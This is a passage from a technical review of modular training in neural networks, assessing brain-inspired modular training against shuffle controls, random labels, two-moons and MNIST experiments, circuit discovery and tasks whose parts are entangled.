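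Networks trained with L1 did much better on the polynomial task, where they received two numbers and had to compute 512 polynomials built from the same eight terms, such as x² and x²y². All five networks beat their shuffled copies after pruning, and three did before pruning. L1 gave opposite results on images and on a task with many shared parts, which suggests that the task matters too. But the polynomial task also has only two inputs and far more outputs, which could contribute to the difference.

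The random-label experiment is a bigger problem for inferring a task's structure from a network's wiring. Filan and colleagues trained networks without dropout on 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels. The networks memorized them all, and all ten beat their shuffled copies by about as much as networks trained on MNIST did. Networks trained on 60,000 random images learned nothing and did no better than their shuffled copies. Learning therefore produced the clusters even though the labels followed no rule. Beating the shuffled copies shows that training arranged the weights, but not that the task has parts.

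Comparing two tasks with the same kind of input is more informative. Filan and colleagues placed two narrowed images side by side. In one task, both images belonged to the same class, which the network had to name. In the other, the network had to give the last digit of the sum of the two class numbers. The second task requires information from both images, but the network can process each image separately before combining them.

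| Images | Task | Trained network | Shuffled copies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Same class | 8.92 | 9.04 | 0.11 |
| MNIST | Sum of classes | 8.46 | 9.18 | 0.72 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Same class | 8.45 | 8.80 | 0.35 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Sum of classes | 8.64 | 9.05 | 0.41 |

On both image sets, the networks that added the classes beat their shuffled copies by a wider margin than the other networks did. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the raw n-cut would have given the opposite order. Comparing networks with their shuffled copies can therefore change which task seems more modular.

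### Choosing the right shuffle for a spatial network

An ordinary shuffle is too weak a baseline for a network with a length penalty because shuffling also destroys the short connections. For example, a ring of 200 nodes, each linked to its two nearest neighbors on each side, has a best Q of about 0.83. A random graph with the same number of links scores about 0.5, so the ring passes the shuffle test even though no learning produced it.

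A fairer test for BIMT would shuffle weights only between connections of the same length in the same layer, leaving sparsity and connection cost unchanged. If the trained network still had a higher Q than the shuffled one, neither the number nor the length of its connections could explain the difference. The memorized random images show that the task might not explain it either, so researchers should run the same comparison on networks trained with random labels.

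*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) illustrates how much a control can matter, although it did not measure Q. The study compared a network wired like part of a fly's brain with randomly wired ones. The fly-wired network seemed to learn faster and need less activity, but both kinds of network had started from weights trained for the fly wiring. Starting from new random weights removed the learning advantage and most of the activity advantage. The rest disappeared when the random wiring also matched the fly wiring in each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections. This control was weak because its rewiring left at least two thirds of the connections in place.

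A control with random labels can also mislead. In modular addition, one could replace the 59 × 59 table of answers with random numbers and train the network to memorize it. Memorizing would probably require more connections than learning the rule, and denser networks tend to have a lower Q. Q could then fall because of density alone, and the fall could be mistaken for evidence that the task supplies the modules. The comparison should use networks of similar sparsity, or measure how far each network's Q exceeds that of its own shuffled copies.

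### Rotating the inputs and coupling the outputs

A random rotation keeps the information in the inputs but makes each new input a weighted sum of all the old ones. In the independence formula, both outputs would then depend on all four new inputs, so the inputs could not be divided into a separate group for each output.

The network could still undo the rotation in its first layer and keep the two halves separate in later layers, so researchers should look at each layer as well as the overall Q. The first layer should become dense if the modules reflect the task, though later layers may stay divided. If the penalty alone produces the modules, the first layer should remain clustered, perhaps with lower accuracy.

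Gradual coupling changes the target instead. The second output of the independence formula is (x₁ + x₃)³, which ignores x₂. Adding ε·x₂ to it makes the two halves of the task dependent, to a degree set by ε. This tests more directly than Q whether the wiring follows the task, because the added term implies which connections should appear.

A very small ε would probably not affect the network that BIMT produces. Suppose one neuron already carries x₂ and a single connection of length 1.1 could take it to the second output. If the prediction loss is averaged over the two outputs, a small weight on this connection lowers that loss by about ε/3 per unit of weight and raises the penalty by 1.1λ. Training would then keep the connection only if ε were larger than about 3.3λ. This threshold is 0.033 in the middle phase of BIMT's formula training, where λ is 0.01, and 0.0033 in the last phase.

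Leaving out a term with ε = 0.03 would add only about 0.00015 to the loss, or 2 per cent of the loss BIMT's networks reached on this formula. Neither the diagram nor the loss would reveal the dependence. A useful experiment would therefore include values of ε well above the threshold. If the halves still looked separate when ε was 0.5, the penalty would be hiding a large part of the task.

Experiments on other networks have varied how entangled a task is, but this version would change only one term in one of BIMT's own formulas.

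### Do the same modules return?

Training a network several times can show whether its modules keep the same members. BIMT's small standard deviations for Q do not show this, because different groupings can have the same score. On the ring, for example, shifting all the cuts together changes the groups but not Q. Researchers could compare runs with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They should compare only the inputs and outputs, because a hidden neuron in one run has no fixed counterpart in another.

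The starting positions also need to vary. If related inputs begin side by side in every run, a penalty on distance may group them every time, whatever the task. Disagreement between runs is hard to interpret when a task has several equally good solutions. In modular addition, for example, networks may learn different frequencies, each of which can reflect the mathematics of the task.

### Switching off modules in navigation networks

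Soligo and colleagues ran the ablation test on networks with a length penalty and neuron swaps. The networks controlled an agent that moved through small grids to reach a goal or one of two keys. Their input was the coordinates of objects relative to the agent, and their output was a direction. After training, the networks had modules for different axes of movement.

The researchers disabled a module by setting all its parameters to −50. In a three-dimensional grid, disabling one module reduced forward and backward moves by 83 per cent. In the key task, disabling another reduced up and down moves by 95 per cent. With a weaker penalty on the key task, disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 91 per cent, while disabling the other reduced left and right moves by only 42 per cent.

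These results are stronger evidence than a high Q that the modules have distinct functions. Part of the effect may be automatic, since a module that includes the output neurons for up and down will suppress those moves when its parameters are very negative. But in the grids with moving obstacles, the share of moves that ended in failure did not rise, so the remaining modules still produced sensible moves. Like the independence formula, the task is mostly a positive control, because moving towards a goal divides naturally by axis.

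One task in the same study, the video game Pong, is close to a control without separate parts because the player moves along only one axis. The penalized network formed a single sparse module on this task, not several. But Pong is simple and needs little wiring, so the network may have had too few connections left to divide into modules.

The penalty preserved shared information in one of the other tasks and removed it in another. In the key task, both modules need the identity of the target key, and they kept sharing it even under the strongest penalty. In the grids with obstacles, the modules became fully independent under a strong penalty, and the networks responded more to the goal than to the obstacles. Avoiding an obstacle requires its position on every axis, because it blocks a vertical move only if it is directly above or below the agent. The modules were therefore probably more separate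 than the parts of the task. When modules first appeared, the average return (here the success rate) had fallen by about 12 per cent in the grids with obstacles, compared with 0.8 per cent in the key task.

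## Two-moons and MNIST: sparse classifiers without an obvious division of labour

We can work out before training how the formula, modular addition and permutation tasks divide into subtasks. Liu and colleagues also trained BIMT networks to sort points into two crescents (two moons) and images into ten digits (MNIST). Neither of these tasks comes with a list of subtasks that we can check the network's modules against.

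### Two outputs and one decision

In the standard version of two-moons, the upper crescent is a half circle from (−1, 0) through (0, 1) to (1, 0), and the lower one runs from (0, 0.5) through (1, −0.5) to (2, 0.5). No straight line separates them, because the tip of each crescent reaches inside the other.

The network receives a point's coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and computes a score for each class, z₁ and z₂. The softmax function turns these into probabilities. The probability of Class 1 is

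1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂))

and Class 2 gets the rest. Both probabilities depend on both coordinates, and each determines the other, so there are no independent outputs to separate.

Two-moons is still not a clean example of a task without parts, because an additive score can separate the crescents. A curve x₂ = g(x₁) that rises, falls and rises again can run between them, so the score x₂ − g(x₁) is positive on the upper crescent and negative on the lower one. But the network doesn't have to use this score, because any score with the right sign at every point classifies correctly. Unlike a formula task, which specifies the function to be learned, a classification task allows many functions, only some of which split into parts.

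### Six neurons and a curved boundary

Liu and colleagues kept the same settings as for the formulas but used cross-entropy as the prediction loss. The trained network had only six useful hidden neurons and classified every point correctly. One reason they give for wanting sparse classifiers is that a simpler boundary may generalize better. These results cannot show whether it does, because in their journal version, networks trained with plain L1 or no penalty also reached 100 per cent accuracy.

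So few weights remained that Liu and colleagues could write the score as a formula. In the first hidden layer, one neuron takes x₂ as input and three take x₁. Of these three, one is active when x₁ < −0.05, another when x₁ > 0 and the third when x₁ > 0.89. A curve between the crescents has to bend near 0 and near 1, so these neurons probably produce the bends. This is a division of labour among single neurons, and we would expect something like it in any network that builds a curve from bent pieces.

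However, the printed formula cannot be exactly right. With the crescents in their standard positions, it misclassifies the inner tip of each one. Rescaling the axes would not fix this, because the score rises with x₂ and falls with x₁ almost everywhere, so its boundary never turns back down. At least one term is probably misprinted or missing.

Liu and colleagues also set each remaining weight to zero in turn and redrew the boundary. Every removal caused some misclassifications, so none of the remaining weights is redundant. This is evidence of sparsity but not of modularity, which would require a group of neurons whose removal impairs one task and leaves another intact. Two-moons can't provide that evidence because it has only one task.

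### Why one output lost its connections

Liu and colleagues divide the training into three phases. Up to step 1,000, the network mainly learned to fit the data. From step 1,000 to step 3,000, it became sparser, with useful neurons connected to both outputs. After that, the connections to the Class 2 output disappeared, and the finished network used only the Class 1 output.

They describe this one-sided wiring without explaining it, but it can be derived from the penalty. Suppose a hidden neuron has weights v₁ and v₂ to the two outputs. It changes z₁ − z₂ by v₁ − v₂ times its activity, so the predictions depend only on the difference between the weights. The network can produce a difference of 1 with weights of 1 and 0, 0.5 and −0.5, or 0 and −1.

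The table compares the penalties for a neuron directly opposite the Class 1 output. BIMT's settings for this task place the two outputs a distance of 1 apart, so the neuron's connections to them have lengths of 0.1 and 1.1.

| Weights to Class 1 and Class 2 | L2 | L1 | Connection cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0 and −1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |

L2 favors an equal split, and plain L1 is indifferent. The connection cost is lowest when the nearer output carries everything. This holds for any two lengths d₁ and d₂, because if the Class 1 output carries a share t of the difference, the cost per unit is

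t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂

which changes in a straight line with t. Its minimum is therefore at one end, unless the two lengths are equal.

The derivation fits the reported phases. The prediction loss pushes v₁ and v₂ by equal amounts in opposite directions, so both outputs should gain connections at first. Only the difference in length then shifts the weight to one output. This is slow because the Adam optimizer, which Liu and colleagues used, typically changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step, here 0.001. Shifting a weight of 2 or 3 from one output to the other would therefore take thousands of steps.

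The derivation does not fully explain why every neuron connected to the same output, because it would also allow some neurons to connect only to Class 1 and others only to Class 2. A possible reason is that both terms of the score in the printed formula use the same x₂ neuron. Placing neurons that share an input close together shortens their connections, and neurons that are close together usually have the same nearest output. Plain L1 does not favour dropping an output in this way, so the wiring of the L1 networks would test the explanation. Liu and colleagues report the accuracy and Q of those networks but not their wiring.

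The final graph uses only one of the two outputs because of the penalty and the layout. The same classifier could have used the other output, or both, with identical predictions, so we can't infer anything about the two classes from the wiring, including that the network detects one crescent and treats the other as the default. BIMT had a slightly higher Q than the other methods on this task, but calling the network "modular" adds little to calling it sparse.

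### Ten digits in three dimensions

To preserve the arrangement of the 28 × 28 pixels in an MNIST image, Liu and colleagues placed the neurons of each layer on a flat grid and stacked the grids in three dimensions. Each first-layer neuron's connections to one region of the image are therefore penalized least, so any grouping by region would partly reflect the layout they chose.

The network trained for 40,000 steps, with λ set to 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.3 for 10,000 steps each. For the formulas, λ fell again in the last phase, but here the penalty was strongest at the end.

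The software cannot be multiplying the summed connection cost by these values of λ. With λ at 0.3, one weight of size 1 on the shortest connection, which has length 0.5, would add 0.15 to the loss. Always guessing the average answer gives a mean squared error of only 0.09 per output. Minimizing the loss would therefore mean removing nearly all the weights, and the resulting network could not recognize ten digits. The software probably averages the cost over the weights instead of summing it. If it did so for the formulas too, the penalty there was also much weaker than the printed λ would give with a summed cost.

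In the preprint, accuracy was 98.5 per cent without BIMT and 98.0 per cent with it. The journal version gives averages over five runs.

| Training | MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 98.5 ± 0.2% |
| L1 | 98.4 ± 0.3% |
| BIMT | 98.2 ± 0.3% |

On MNIST's 10,000 test images, the average drop in accuracy of 0.3 percentage points amounts to 30 more errors, which is about the size of the variation between runs. BIMT therefore simplified the network with almost no loss of accuracy.

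### What Liu and colleagues saw in the digit network

Liu and colleagues report that the network became "more modular and sparser over time". Their observations support "sparser" better than "more modular". For example, the network dropped the pixels at the border of the image, which are always zero. The weights on these pixels don't affect any prediction, so the prediction loss does not stop them from shrinking, and plain L1 would also remove them. Sparsity alone can also make a network easier to divide into clusters. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reports this effect in pruned networks trained on random data.

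Liu and colleagues ranked the first-layer neurons by the total size of their incoming weights and found 38 with large totals. They compared the patterns these neurons respond to with those in the middle and later layers of convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. The neurons detected more than edges, responding to relationships across larger parts of the image. The distance penalty had therefore not confined each neuron to a tiny patch of pixels. But Liu and colleagues did not report which digits depend on which of the 38 neurons.

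They also noticed that most weights in one of the later layers were negative and most in the other were positive. They call this "pattern mismatching", because the presence of a pattern would tend to count against a digit. In the main text, the negative weights are in the middle layer and the positive ones in the last, but a figure caption in the appendix reverses them. The general idea holds in either order, because a path through one mostly negative layer and one mostly positive layer tends to lower the final score. Pattern mismatching describes the whole network and does not divide it into parts.

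The swaps placed the outputs for 1 and 7 next to each other, which Liu and colleagues say is "probably due to their similarity". Swaps do tend to bring together outputs that use the same hidden neurons. But if the ten outputs were lined up in random order, any given pair would be neighbors one time in five. At least five pairs of digits look alike (1 and 7, 4 and 9, 3 and 8, 3 and 5, 7 and 9), so we would expect about one of these pairs to be neighbors by chance. And if 1 and 7 are neighbors because they share hidden neurons, their closeness is evidence of shared work rather than separate modules.

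Liu and colleagues do not identify any module in this network that performs its own subtask. A reviewer who otherwise praised the paper wrote that interpretation "already becomes more difficult with the largest networks presented in this work", meaning the MNIST network. The reviewer also expected larger networks to vary more from run to run, which would make it harder to find a typical modular structure. In reply, Liu and colleagues suggested that scaling up might require an explicit hierarchy of modules within modules.

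### The search for a circle circuit

Jatin Nainani looked for a subtask in such networks in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (January 2024). A network that recognizes digits might contain a circuit (a small part of the network that carries out a particular task) for detecting the closed circles in 0, 6, 8 and 9. Nainani trained MNIST networks in the same five ways that Liu and colleagues had compared on the product formula.

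The search used activation patching. For example, the network processes an 8, and the software stores every neuron's activity. The network then processes a 3, which looks like an 8 with its circles left open. The software replaces one neuron's activity with its stored value from the 8 and checks whether the outputs move closer to those for the 8. After repeating this for every neuron, it keeps the neurons in each layer that bring the outputs closest. Nainani used 5 and 6 as a second pair, and searched for a straight-line circuit with the pairs 1 and 3, 4 and 9, and 7 and 9.

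The table shows averages over 50 resamples of 500 images, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for the output difference. This is the difference between the circuit's outputs and the whole network's, so lower is better. Sparsity is the share of connections that the circuit leaves out.

| Training | Circle: output difference | Circle: sparsity | Circle: search time | Line: output difference | Line: sparsity | Line: search time |
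|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 86.4% | 95.4 s | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 86.4% | 86.5 s |
| L1 | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 95.5% | 94.3 s | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 95.6% | 86.1 s |
| L1 and swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 96.3% | 94.8 s | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 95.8% | 86.9 s |
| L1 and distance | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 98.2% | 94.3 s | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 98.1% | 86.5 s |
| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 98.6% | 93.8 s | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 98.4% | 84.5 s |

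Nainani concludes that BIMT improves both the quality and the efficiency of circuit discovery. BIMT has the best value in every column, but the size of its lead varies. On the line task, its output difference is almost the same as plain L1's. BIMT's circle circuit recognized 3s and 8s correctly 97.04 per cent of the time, and plain L1's did so 96.08 per cent of the time.

Nainani apparently trained only one network of each kind, so the confidence intervals reflect variation between images but not between training runs. The table's rows for L1 with and without swaps give a rough idea of the variation between runs. Swaps only rearrange the network, so the two rows should match, apart from chance and any effect of the swaps on the optimizer. They differ by 0.39 in output difference on circles and 0.31 on lines, and by 0.5 and 0.8 seconds in search time. BIMT's advantage over plain L1 is clearly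 larger than the gap between these rows for the circle output difference (1.07), but not for the line output difference (0.05) or the circle search time (0.6 seconds).

Compared with no penalty, BIMT shortened the search by only about 2 per cent on each task, but training with swaps took considerably longer and needed about one and a half times as much memory.

The clearest difference is in sparsity. BIMT's circle circuit kept 1.4 per cent of the connections, while plain L1's kept 4.5 per cent. But as Nainani notes, networks that are already sparse produce sparser circuits, and L1 with distance weighting kept almost the same percentage as BIMT.

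### A small circuit or a circle module

A small circuit would be evidence of a circle module if its neurons detected circles in general and did little else. The patching method doesn't establish either. It finds neurons that distinguish an 8 from a 3, but these digits differ in more than their circles. Adding a stroke at the lower left helps turn a 3 into an 8, and the same stroke turns a 5 into a 6. A neuron that detects ink at the lower left could therefore distinguish both pairs of digits without detecting closed circles.

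The line task has a similar problem. A 9 differs from a 4 mainly in having a closed top, so the search for straight lines could return the same neurons as the search for circles. Nainani does not report how much the two circuits overlap, or whether the pair 5 and 6 yields the same neurons as the pair 3 and 8.

The method also always finds a circuit, even if circle detection is spread evenly over the whole network, because it keeps a fixed number of the best neurons in each layer. A stronger test would switch the circuit off and measure the accuracy on every digit. If the circuit is a circle module, the network should get worse at 0, 6, 8 and 9 and stay good at 1, 2 and 7. Switching off the same number of random neurons would serve as a comparison.

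Nainani also raises the possibility that making a network very sparse could leave it with so few neurons that each has to respond to several unrelated patterns. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they would make a smaller circuit harder to interpret. Nainani's results therefore show that BIMT networks can distinguish similar digits with fewer connections, but not that they contain a circle module.

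### Modules assigned in advance

*Interpretability in Gated Modular Neural Networks* (Krishnamurthy and Watkins, 2021) studies networks built with separate modules and a gate that selects which module handles each image. The architectures and training methods of the time did not divide MNIST or Fashion-MNIST into good, interpretable subtasks. If separate modules and a gate are not enough to produce such a division on MNIST, we should not expect a penalty on distance to do so by itself.

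Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, assigned neurons to modules without a gate. They divided the neurons on either side of a layer of weights into four equal blocks and rewarded the network for keeping its connections within matching blocks. Their measure of clusterability is

C = (sum of squared weights within blocks) / (sum of all squared weights)

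and they minimized the prediction loss minus λC. The blocks had no assigned roles, so the network could choose what each one did. Unlike BIMT, the method involves no distances, and the researchers decide the number of modules and their members.

Golechha and colleagues ran their main image experiments on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. Ordinary training left these networks mixed. When the researchers used a clustering algorithm to divide one into two groups, C was only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division.

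To see what the blocks had learned, Golechha and colleagues ran the network with only one block switched on, and then with only that block switched off. The first test shows whether a block is sufficient to recognize a class, and the second whether it is necessary. In the modular network, one block was both sufficient and necessary for recognizing trucks. Another recognized ships almost by itself and also helped with airplanes and birds. They suggest that this block may respond to a pointed front, which all three share.

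These results look like the division of labour missing from BIMT's digit network, but Golechha and colleagues also found blocks that specialized in particular classes when they divided up a network trained without the modularity term. Their earlier paper, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), reported that modular training gave clusters with "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for the CIFAR-10 classes. The 2025 paper is less optimistic and concludes that the modular networks were no more specialized than ordinary ones.

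We should expect some specialization however we divide a network. If we divide a layer into four arbitrary blocks, one block will usually contain more of the neurons that matter for recognizing trucks than the others do. So even if switching off a cluster in BIMT's MNIST network mostly affected one digit, we would need to compare that effect with the effect of switching off groups of the same size in an ordinary network.

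Modular training did make the circuits smaller. After Golechha and colleagues removed the connections that a class did not need, ordinary networks retained on average 61 per cent more parameters per class than modular ones, and the results on MNIST were similar. Overall sparsity is unlikely to explain this, because the modularity term penalized only 1,024 connections in a network of 271,424 parameters. The training apparently reorganized the circuits without making the blocks more specialized.

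The smaller circuits Nainani found in BIMT networks may simply reflect sparsity, since BIMT penalizes every weight. But even where sparsity is not the explanation, as in Golechha and colleagues' networks, smaller circuits do not imply that each module has its own subtask. They suggest that they may have looked for specialization at the wrong level of detail, and that a method for detecting subtasks automatically would help. The same could be true of MNIST, where researchers chose the candidate subtasks beforehand, such as recognizing circles, strokes or individual digits.

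More recently, *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) proposes dividing the inputs instead of the wiring. It also splits layers into blocks without assigned roles, but its training objective encourages the network to use one block per layer for each input and to use all the blocks about equally often. The objective therefore imposes a division of labour but doesn't specify which inputs each block handles. The class labels play no part in choosing the block, so if the blocks came to handle different classes, the network would have found that grouping itself.

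## Tasks whose parts are entangled

The two halves of BIMT's independence formula are unrelated, but in most tasks the parts overlap. They may use the same inputs, depend on the same intermediate results or vary together in the data, so the given inputs do not split cleanly. Such tasks are a harder test for a method that looks for modules, because the correct result may be a partial division or none.

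Most of the relevant experiments used evolution, pruning, a penalty on activity, or modules that the researchers fixed in advance, rather than BIMT. They show how overlap affects networks in general, but we can only infer from them how it would affect networks trained with BIMT.

### How much one half needs from the other

Neuroscientists suspected long before BIMT that the need to limit wiring might make brains modular. Clune and colleagues, who trace the idea to Santiago Ramón y Cajal in 1899, tested it on evolving networks. Their retina task is mildly entangled because the network must combine information from both halves of the retina to give a single answer, which is "yes" only if both halves contain an object.

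With a connection cost, the networks often combined the two halves late. In 39 per cent of runs, one node perfectly detected objects on the left and another did so on the right. No run without the cost produced such a pair. The division did not depend on the order of the inputs. When Clune and colleagues placed the inputs in random order, median Q was 0.35, not significantly different from the 0.42 they found with the halves side by side. Penalizing the number of connections instead of their length also gave similar results. Distance was therefore not essential, which fits BIMT's scores on three of its formulas, where plain L1 gave most of the increase in Q.

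Clune and colleagues call their control task, detecting whether any four pixels are on, non-modular because it requires information from all the inputs. The left-and-right task does too, so the two contrast less than it seems. They differ in how much information one half has to pass on. The table shows how many different messages the left half might need to send for the network to get every answer right.

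| Task | Messages from the left half |
|---|---|
| Object on both sides | 2 (object or no object) |
| Four pixels on | 5 (from no pixels on to all four) |
| Random answers to all 256 patterns | Almost always 16 (one for each left pattern) |

A network can count the pixels on the left, count those on the right and add the two numbers. The task is therefore compositional, but any other division of the pixels into two groups would work equally well. Some of the modularity that the connection cost produced on this task may reflect this real but arbitrary split. Clune and colleagues also found that randomly generated networks with lower connection costs tended to be more modular regardless of performance, which is better evidence that the cost alone has an effect. A task with random answers would be a stricter control, but networks this small could probably not learn it.

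The formula x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁ needs a similar caution. It has no split among its inputs, which makes it a suitable control for BIMT's formulas, but it is equal to

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)²/3 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4 − (x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃)²/12

A network can compute these three sums in its first layer and then square each in a separate channel, so modules in the later layers would reflect real structure. The formula can test whether a penalty groups inputs that do not belong together, but not whether the penalty creates modules in the later layers.

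In general, a control task can lack only a particular kind of split. Qian and colleagues point to the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, which says that every continuous function of several variables can be built from sums and functions of one variable. Even when a task clearly has parts, the division that matters may not be obvious. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) describes robot locomotion as a task that has a modular structure but no obvious best division, and that may not need to be divided.

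### Parts mixed by a rotation

Qian and colleagues entangled their four independent functions by mixing two of them with a 45-degree rotation. In one task, the rotation mixes the inputs before the functions act:

y₂ = f₂((x₂ + x₃)/√2), y₃ = f₃((x₃ − x₂)/√2)

In the other, it mixes the results afterwards:

y₂ = (f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃))/√2, y₃ = (f₃(x₃) − f₂(x₂))/√2

In both tasks, y₂ and y₃ each depend on x₂ and x₃, while y₁ and y₄ still depend on one input each. The Jacobian therefore has three blocks instead of four.

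Qian and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on each task, using their weighted-activity penalty. When the task mixed the inputs, the weights into the first hidden layer formed three modules, and the weights in every later layer formed four. When the task mixed the results, the network kept four modules until the last layer of weights, where two of the channels crossed. In both cases, the network separated the four underlying functions and confined the mixing to a single layer.

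This is a small version of the rotation test that would help explain BIMT's modules, and we would expect this outcome if modules follow the task. But the penalty was not spatial, and the mixing was easy to undo because one layer of weights can perform any rotation. Undoing a nonlinear mixture might take several layers.

BIMT has passed one test of this kind. The network it trained on the product formula contained two parallel modules, even though the formula's outputs mix the two products by rotating and rescaling them.

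Qian and colleagues write that a network with their penalty "remains capable of learning non-modular solutions". The rotation experiments partly support this, since the penalty did not prevent the mixing that each task required. However, every task the paper describes is built from functions of one variable, so the effect of the penalty on a target without such parts remains untested there.

### Inputs that serve two parts

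Two parts of a task may also share some inputs. Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, varied this overlap in Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are 0 or 1. They described each function as a graph of simple logical operations, so they knew its parts in advance.

Their method makes a network sparse by pruning. It first removes the hidden neurons that matter least to the loss, then the connections with the smallest weights. After each removal it retrains the network, and it stops when the network can no longer match its original accuracy. After pruning, it groups the neurons in each layer by which later neurons they can influence, and merges strongly connected groups across layers.

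One of the first four functions that Patil and colleagues tested had no separable or reused parts, so the correct result was a single module. They ran 36 trials per function (three widths, three depths and four random seeds) and report a high success rate on these four functions when the network was deeper than the function's graph. Their method can return a single module because it tests whether a layer should be divided at all. Calculating Newman's Q involves no such test. But the method depends on thresholds, and Patil and colleagues used different ones for Boolean functions and images.

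Patil and colleagues then took two sub-functions with four inputs each and increased the number of shared inputs from zero to four. As the overlap grew, the method became less likely to recover the correct groups of inputs. With three shared inputs, it often put the early hidden neurons into a single module, although deeper networks still separated the two groups of outputs. With all four shared, it sometimes found one module throughout the network and sometimes one early module followed by two later ones. In a few layouts, it found structures that they could not match to any valid graph of the function.

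A single early module is not necessarily a mistake. When two sub-functions use the same inputs, they may share intermediate results, and a network with few neurons can save some by computing these results once. Patil and colleagues suggest that removing too many hidden neurons encourages this sharing.

Béna and Goodman found that scarcity had the opposite effect in their networks of two modules. When both modules received both digits, they specialized much less than when each received only its own digit, but specialization increased when the modules were too small to recognize both. The results probably differ because Béna and Goodman fixed the boundary between the modules in advance. If neither module can do all the work, dividing it makes good use of both. Pruning acts on a layer without boundaries, where one shared neuron can replace two separate ones. BIMT is closer to pruning in this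 respect, so we should expect it to merge parts as well as separate them on tasks with shared inputs.

### Results that several tasks reuse

Several outputs can depend on the same intermediate result, even when no other part of the task uses that result's inputs. Evolution does not reliably produce networks that mirror such a hierarchy. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016) found that even on hierarchical tasks, networks evolved to be hierarchical only with a connection cost.

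A part can be easier to find when more outputs use it. Patil and colleagues varied the number of outputs that depended on each sub-function from one to eight, and their method succeeded more often as the number grew. Computing a result once and passing it to eight outputs requires far fewer connections than computing it eight times, whereas a network saves little by separately computing a result that only one output needs.

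The results on images were less clear-cut. When a network had to identify two MNIST digits shown side by side, the method found two completely separate modules in 33 of 36 trials. Patil and colleagues then showed the network two digits from 0 to 7 and trained it to compute three logical functions of the digits' three-bit binary forms. The method reliably found the three output modules, but it found separate input modules only in deeper networks. It rarely divided the middle layers, where the network had to convert the recognized digits into bits and combine them.

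In *Growing Brains*, Liu and colleagues tested BIMT on reused subtasks by training a recurrent network on 20 cognitive tasks. The network had 400 hidden neurons on a square grid, and about 100 of them were important after training. To find functional clusters, Liu and colleagues measured how much each neuron's activity varied during each task and grouped neurons with similar profiles. Because a neuron's activity can vary strongly during several tasks, a cluster could serve one task or many.

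Liu and colleagues write that the best solution would have clusters for subtasks and share them across tasks. They show that the clusters are spatially compact, but do not list which tasks each one serves or report what happens when one is removed. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether BIMT separated the shared subtasks. Switching off each cluster and testing the network on all 20 tasks would help answer this, because losing a shared subtask should impair every task that needs it and leave the others intact.

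The lengths of the connections hint that the clusters worked together. Most strong connections were short, but there was a second peak at a distance of about 0.6, on a grid with sides of length 1. Liu and colleagues attribute this peak to connections between modules. These connections may have survived because the penalty depended only weakly on distance. At the settings used, the penalty per unit of weight was less than three times as large for the longest possible connection as for a connection between neighbors, compared with about 21 times for the formulas. A stronger distance penalty might have removed some of the connections between modules, as seems to have happened in the navigation networks that had to avoid obstacles.

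The 20 tasks also require little interaction between hidden neurons, since a network can solve them even if each hidden neuron feeds back only into itself. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 84 harder tasks, which require neurons to influence one another. Neurons with similar profiles again lay close together, but this result concerns only their location and does not show how the clusters divided the work.

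### Parts that vary together

Parts can be entangled in the data even if they share no inputs. Béna and Goodman give the example of photographs in which horses are more likely to have a green background and cars a gray one. A network that recognizes the background then already has some information about the object.

They reproduced this with their two-digit task by changing how often the two digits were equal. When the digits were strongly correlated, the modules did not specialize. The modules specialized more than usual when the two inputs came from different sets of letters, which made learning to recognize one less useful for recognizing the other.

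Part of the effect of correlation could come from the measure itself. Béna and Goodman's main test trains a small classifier to read each digit from one module's activity. They rescale the accuracy so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1, and subtract the score for the other digit from the score for the module's own. Suppose that a module recognizes its own digit perfectly and receives nothing from the other module. The classifier can still guess that the other digit is the same. If the digits are equal with probability q, and the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other nine digits, specialization is

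1 − (q − 0.1)/0.9

This value is 1 when the digits are independent (q = 0.1), 0.5 when q = 0.55, and 0 when they are always equal. If the classifiers were trained on equally correlated digits, specialization could therefore fall even if the modules worked the same way. Training the network on correlated digits and the classifiers on independent ones would separate the two effects.

Dorrell and colleagues' theory of linear autoencoders gives another reason for caution, because it predicts that the best code can be modular even when variables are strongly correlated, provided that all their extreme combinations still occur. The theory does not apply directly to Béna and Goodman's task, where the digits are categories rather than quantities with a highest and lowest value. Still, it suggests that the range of combinations in the data may matter as well as the strength of the correlation.

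Béna and Goodman imposed the structure and measured the function, whereas BIMT lets the structure form, and its function must then be determined. Béna and Goodman's results also show that Q distinguishes poorly between networks near the upper end of its scale, where specialization changes most sharply. With 25 neurons in each module, there are 625 possible connections in each direction. A network with one connection each way has a Q of 0.498, and a network with ten has a Q of 0.484.

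In recurrent networks, specialization also varies over time. When Béna and Goodman delayed communication between modules, specialization dropped as soon as a large amount of information could pass. When they switched on only one digit, both modules began to represent it. A module may therefore have one job early in a trial and a different one later, which a single diagram of the weights cannot show. The same could be true of the clusters in *Growing Brains*.

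### Too few layers or too few examples

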